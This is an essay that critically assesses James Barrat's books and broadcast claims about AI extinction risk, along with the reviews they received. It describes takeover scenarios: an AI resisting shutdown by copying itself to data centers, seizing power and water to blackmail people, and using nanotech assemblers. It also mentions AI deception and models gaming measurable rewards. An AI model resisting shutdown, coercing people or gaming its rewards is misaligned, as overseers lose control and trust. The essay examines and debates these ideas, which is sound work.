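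Barrat gave no such figures in the broadcast. The host quoted 2 percent for Sam Altman of OpenAI and about 25 percent for Dario Amodei of Anthropic. When Barrat said "probably greater than 2%", he was talking about car crashes. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), estimates of a 10 or 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe had moved from specialist circles into public debate by September 2026.

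### Blackouts and nanobots

A listener named Jeff complained to WXXI that guests never explain how AI would destroy civilization. Barrat first answered that if AI took down the power grid, refrigeration would fail, food would run out, and by an estimate that "Congress made some time ago" only one American in ten would be alive a year later.

The figure seems to go back to a July 2008 House Armed Services Committee hearing on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that can wreck electronics. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a novel, *One Second After*, in which nine in ten Americans die within a year. William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat, replied that a basically rural economy could probably support about a tenth of the population. The figure assumes damage that lasts for a year across the whole country. A cyberattack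 that left most equipment intact would do far less harm, and even the novel's death rate would leave more than 30 million Americans alive.

Another listener, Dallas, asked why an AI that resists being turned off would cut its own electricity. Barrat suggested that a system in California could black out the East Coast, or that it would find its own source of power, though "I can't tell you what that is". This fits badly with his claim that AI would protect itself by copying itself to countless data centers, since a blackout would switch many of them off. His 2013 version made more sense. In "The Busy Child", the machine seizes electricity, fuel and water to blackmail people into building what it needs, a plan that requires the grid to keep working.

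Barrat's other main route is nanotechnology. Tiny machines called assemblers would take apart matter, including people, and rebuild it as computing hardware. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler that copies itself, and Barrat calls the device "hypothetical" in his chapter.

His arithmetic for it is also wrong. He writes that if each copy takes a minute and a half, there will be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours. At that rate, reaching 68 billion would take 36 doublings, or 54 minutes. Ten hours would allow 400 doublings, which would produce more machines than there are atoms in the observable universe. The 68 billion figure is correct if each copy takes a thousand seconds, as in K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which is probably where Barrat got the example.

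The corrected sum still leaves out food and energy. Some bacteria can double about every twenty minutes, close to Drexler's rate, but they haven't consumed the planet, because they use up whatever they are growing on. This doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes nanotechnology among the dangers that faster research might bring. But designing an assembler would take a lot of laboratory work, which AI speeds up less than other kinds of research.

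Barrat's summary of the 2025 book also includes more ordinary dangers, such as automated weapons that escalate a war before anyone can intervene. He compares this to the flash crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms sent US share prices plunging within minutes. The crash illustrates the speed well, but prices recovered most of their losses the same day, and regulators soon introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. Barrat told WXXI that people need a "chastening accident" and that AI's accidents tend to be "terminal", although his own example, the flash crash, was chastening.

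A listener named Joe asked whether an AI that used up the Earth's resources would destroy itself. Barrat replied that a machine a thousand times more intelligent would have a thousand times better foresight. He had answered Dallas similarly. That reply could be made to any practical objection, so it adds no evidence for a particular scenario. A YouTube commenter pointed out that people, not AI, are building the data centers. Barrat said it was "just a matter of time" before data centers built themselves, conceding that they don't yet.

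### What Barrat would do

In 2013 Barrat mainly wanted AI developers to talk to each other. He proposed a public-private partnership, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which they would share ideas about security. He also wanted a conference modeled on the 1970s meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists who had paused their work on recombinant DNA agreed on safety rules. AI researchers did meet at Asilomar in January 2017, at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, and endorsed a list of 23 principles, but they did not pause their work.

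His 2026 proposals are much more drastic. Asked whether the first step was to stop AI right now, he answered, "let's just unplug it". He would take AI off the internet and away from children and critical infrastructure, and fund a "Los Alamos project" to make it safe. In 2013 he had pointed hopefully to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on friendly AI. He now says the institute has worked on the problem for twenty years without getting anywhere. Omohundro is more hopeful. In a Goodreads endorsement of the 2025 book, he wrote that he believes the problems Barrat describes have solutions.

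Barrat once cited the IAEA as a model for sharing ideas. He now cites it as a model for regulation, and told WXXI that nobody can open a nuclear power plant without the agency's approval and that AI needs the same. The IAEA does not license power plants; national regulators do. The agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, under agreements those countries have signed. The AI regulator Barrat wants would therefore need authority that governments have never given the IAEA.

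The hardest objection came from a listener named David, who said that China and Russia would carry on if Americans stopped, and that intelligence services would ignore any treaty. Barrat had printed much the same argument in 2013, quoting the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who said that laws against such machines merely ensure that "someone else" builds them. Barrat answered David that China presumably wants to survive too, and that its AI isn't "that great anyway". The first point gives China a motive to sign a treaty, but it doesn't explain how anyone would detect cheating. Barrat also predicted that the two countries will cooperate once they are frightened enough, which would require people to survive the accident that frightens them.

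## What reviewers said, and which objections hold

Few professional critics have challenged Barrat as hard as WXXI's listeners did. Newspaper reviews of *The Intelligence Explosion* seem to be rare. The bookseller PastForward lists only three reviews, all from June 2025, more than two months before the book came out. They appeared in Library Journal, Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly, trade magazines that librarians and booksellers read when deciding what to order.

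### Trade reviews and endorsements

The anonymous reviewer at Publishers Weekly called the book "an alarming horror story" that "frightens more than it convinces", and complained that Barrat includes few alternative perspectives. The reviewer, who wrote only one paragraph, doesn't name an argument that Barrat left out. The reviewer also mistakenly says Barrat grants that "language learning machines are transparent", presumably meaning large language models. Barrat relies on the opacity of these models more than on anything else, and two sentences earlier the reviewer had written that companies can't fully understand them.

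The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews, also anonymous, was warmer, finding the argument passionate and praising the "plentiful notes" as a resource for further reading. The notes fill 37 of the book's 327 pages, according to a library catalog entry. Readers can use them to trace Barrat's claims, but their length doesn't guarantee that he consulted people who disagree with him. One sentence of the reviewer's praise begins with "Agree or disagree", and the excerpt printed with the endorsements at The Nile, another bookseller, starts just after those words.

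Adam Ford, a futurist who runs the website SciFuture, also reviewed the book favorably but wanted more on how to shape an AI's values. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he also supplied one of the book's blurbs.

Most of the other blurb writers already worked on the dangers of AI. They include Omohundro, whose theory of drives Barrat uses, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who co-founded two organizations concerned with such risks. Omohundro praised Barrat for exploring "the many perspectives" on AI, whereas the Publishers Weekly reviewer found that range of perspectives missing.

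Two of the endorsements are more limited than they look. Gary Marcus agreed that people are unprepared but doubted that AGI is only months away. Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics of technology, described Barrat as "among those whose investigations lead him to conclude that the threat is real", but did not make clear whether he shares that conclusion.

Goodreads users gave the book an average of about 3.5 out of 5 across 148 ratings. They are self-selected, and nearly half of the thirty reviewers on the page thank someone for a free copy. But at least nine of the thirty complain that the book is repetitive. Two separately suggested that the material belonged in a magazine article, and another would have cut a third of the book. One attributed the repetition to Barrat's work as a documentary maker, since documentary makers repeat points to make sure viewers hear them.

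Readers disagreed about whether the book offers anything new. Matt Kelland found "very little new" in it even for someone with a passing interest in AI, while others learned a lot. One reviewer recommended it only to people who haven't followed AI at all, and another thought it unsuitable as an introduction.

### How critics received the first book

Kirkus Reviews (2013) called *Our Final Invention* a "thoughtful account" of a minority's worries in a field dominated by enthusiasts. Its 2025 review said *The Intelligence Explosion* would satisfy readers wondering why "many respected researchers" were warning about AI. By then, Barrat had less need to explain why people should take the subject seriously.

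Some of the first book's reviewers had ties to its subject. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks and wrote for Scientific American's blog network, disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another reviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, ran the institute at the time.

Baum was Barrat's friend, but he had criticisms of the book. He admired the interviews and clear explanations but found only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about the danger. He also pointed out that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. Barrat was convinced that trouble was coming, but Baum wrote, "I'm not so sure." He still thought the risk deserved serious attention, because he considered a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid impact, which NASA takes seriously.

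The sharpest criticism came from Peter, a stock-market speculator who writes the Bayesian Investor blog. In February 2014 he called Barrat "insufficiently curious" about why many AI experts disagree with him, and said Barrat treated his critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In Peter's experience, critics who ignored one step of the argument had often considered and rejected an earlier one. For example, someone who doubts that AI can rapidly improve itself may see no need to answer the theory of drives.

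Peter thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to discuss, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Peter wanted more on the possibility that the process would take years. He also wanted Barrat to address whether readers who put the chance of the first AGI conquering the world at 1 percent should worry too.

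He also found a flaw in Barrat's reasoning about Google. Barrat insisted that the company must have an AGI project, although its research director, Peter Norvig, had denied it. Barrat's evidence was that Google would want AGI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so Barrat was right about where the company was heading, but his evidence didn't justify his confidence.

More than one reviewer criticized Barrat's use of history. Peter noted that Barrat always used Europeans and Native Americans as his example of an advanced society meeting a less advanced one. He suggested adding Japan's contact with the West after centuries of isolation, which ended very differently. Allison Berke reviewed Barrat alongside Kurzweil and Bostrom in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US Air Force journal. She wrote that all three neglected earlier fears about technology that never came true.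 Her example was nuclear weapons, which people had also predicted would lead to catastrophe, but cooperation, safeguards and technical limits had averted it.

Berke called Barrat's imagined AI "a killing machine" and thought the problem of control was already visible on a smaller scale, in questions such as how Apple's Siri should respond to a suicidal user. Barrat's second book is closer to what she wanted. According to Goodreads reviewer Lisa Timpf, he cites cases in which AI encouraged people to kill themselves.

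Two criticisms of the first book returned in 2025. The Publishers Weekly reviewer complained about missing perspectives, much as Peter had, and Ford asked for more on AI values, much as Baum had asked for more on solutions. Barrat seems to have put some effort into solutions in the new book. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety research coordinator, wrote in his blurb that it draws them from "a minority of AI scientists", but one Goodreads reader found "only a few ideas".

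### Whether the second book is one-sided

Barrat gives one of his thirteen chapters to the benefits of AI. The Kirkus reviewer says he acknowledges gains in medicine, robotics and scientific research, and Timpf mentions technology that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The publisher advertises AI's "potential for modest benefits", but Barrat's own summary of the book says an intelligence explosion would have "incredible upsides", such as curing diseases and reversing aging.

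None of this answers the complaint, because a person can believe both that AI will cure cancer and that it will later kill everyone. Barrat argues that the same qualities would make a superintelligence both helpful and dangerous. A fair account of the other side would include someone who rejects a step in his argument and explains why.

Reviewers mention Barrat quoting Russell, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who all share his alarm. He also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who are building the technology, and Kelland was struck by quotations that show they know how dangerous it is. Quoting these people gives readers reason to be skeptical of the companies, but it doesn't help persuade those who doubt that AI will cause extinction.

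Such skeptics are easy to find. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Katja Grace led, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many researchers therefore share Barrat's worry, but few share his expectation that humanity won't survive. The charge of one-sidedness is fair. It doesn't make his argument wrong, but readers have to look elsewhere for the best replies to it.

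### Whether he overstates the technology

In November 2025 a Goodreads reviewer called WiseB praised the book as "societal warning literature" but considered it unreliable as technical analysis. WiseB listed seven faults without explaining any of them. Some of these criticisms have held up much better than others, so each needs checking separately.

WiseB has a good case on emergent abilities, the "surprise skills" such as translation that Barrat says nobody programmed in. Developers don't program in grammar either, because a model learns nearly everything from its training data, which includes many translations and a lot of code.

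Some sudden leaps may also come from how researchers score a test. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will solve about 11 percent of such problems. At 95 percent per step, it will solve about 60 percent. The underlying skill has improved gradually, but the graph of scores looks as if a new ability has appeared. Developers may still fail to predict the jump, so Barrat's more modest point about unpredictability holds.

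WiseB also objected that Barrat treats generative AI as partly autonomous. That objection is now hard to defend. In METR's tests, public models complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person days. A system that can do that without step-by-step instructions is partly autonomous in any ordinary sense.

A related objection is that models can't reach infrastructure by themselves. This is true of many systems but only somewhat reassuring. In the passage Barrat quotes, Russell complains that people give AI the access: "We give it credit cards, bank accounts, social media accounts."

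Whether the objection about deception holds depends on the example. A model that invents a study by a nonexistent Stanford researcher has made an error, and calling it a lie would require evidence that the model had the correct answer and withheld it. Timpf reports that Barrat himself warns against assuming these systems think like people. Barrat has ignored his own warning if WiseB is right that he also implies they decide to mislead.

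WiseB thought Barrat was wrong to suggest that alignment has made no progress. That claim would be too strong, since companies can train models to refuse many harmful requests. But nobody has shown that the same methods will control a system much more capable than the people training it, which is the case that worries Barrat.

The objection to recursive self-improvement is weaker now than when WiseB posted it, because METR has tentative evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But that evidence doesn't support the doubling times Barrat gave WXXI.

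### Common sense and Humanity's First Exam

Kelland wondered how much of the book would be out of date by publication, and another reader advised people to read it immediately for the same reason. One sentence in Barrat's summary is a good test of this worry: "Common sense is not something AI has ever demonstrated."

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and closely related questions, the top five averaged 86 percent.

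Some drop was inevitable, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The weaker models' scores dropped much further. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and consistent performance ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues also designed the exam to be hard for AI, building it from questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. The high scores therefore probably understate how well the best models handle everyday questions.

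The exam is a weak test of common sense, though, because only 16 of its 544 questions belong to the category for commonsense and physical reasoning, which includes gravity and whether hidden objects still exist. The selection rule may partly explain why there are so few, since a question that all five models always answered correctly could not serve as a starting point. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting mugs in a photograph, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and these are closer to poor eyesight than to a lack of common sense.

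Barrat's "ever" was already wrong when the book came out. A leading chatbot in 2025 could explain why a cake shouldn't go in the oven in its cardboard box. He could have correctly written that AI's common sense was unreliable, and the consistency scores still support that complaint. But unreliability could also count against his forecasts. In 2014, a blogger at Quicksilber noted that computers' growing glitchiness might make advanced AI more likely to get out of control, or might be a sign that it would be harder to build than Barrat expected.

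The mistake matters because Barrat uses the sentence to support his example of an AI that eliminates cancer by eliminating people. In 2014, Peter asked on the Bayesian Investor blog whether a machine clever enough to take over the world could also work out what its makers meant. He could imagine either answer and faulted Barrat for not examining the question. Today's models usually interpret requests as people intend, so the simplest version of the cancer story, in which the machine misunderstands the request, has become less believable.

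A machine can understand a request and still pursue something else. Developers often train models by rewarding results they can measure, and a model may learn to produce those results even when it can describe what the developers wanted. Barrat could drop the remark about common sense and keep his warning, but he would then have to explain why training would produce a machine that understands people's wishes but disregards them.
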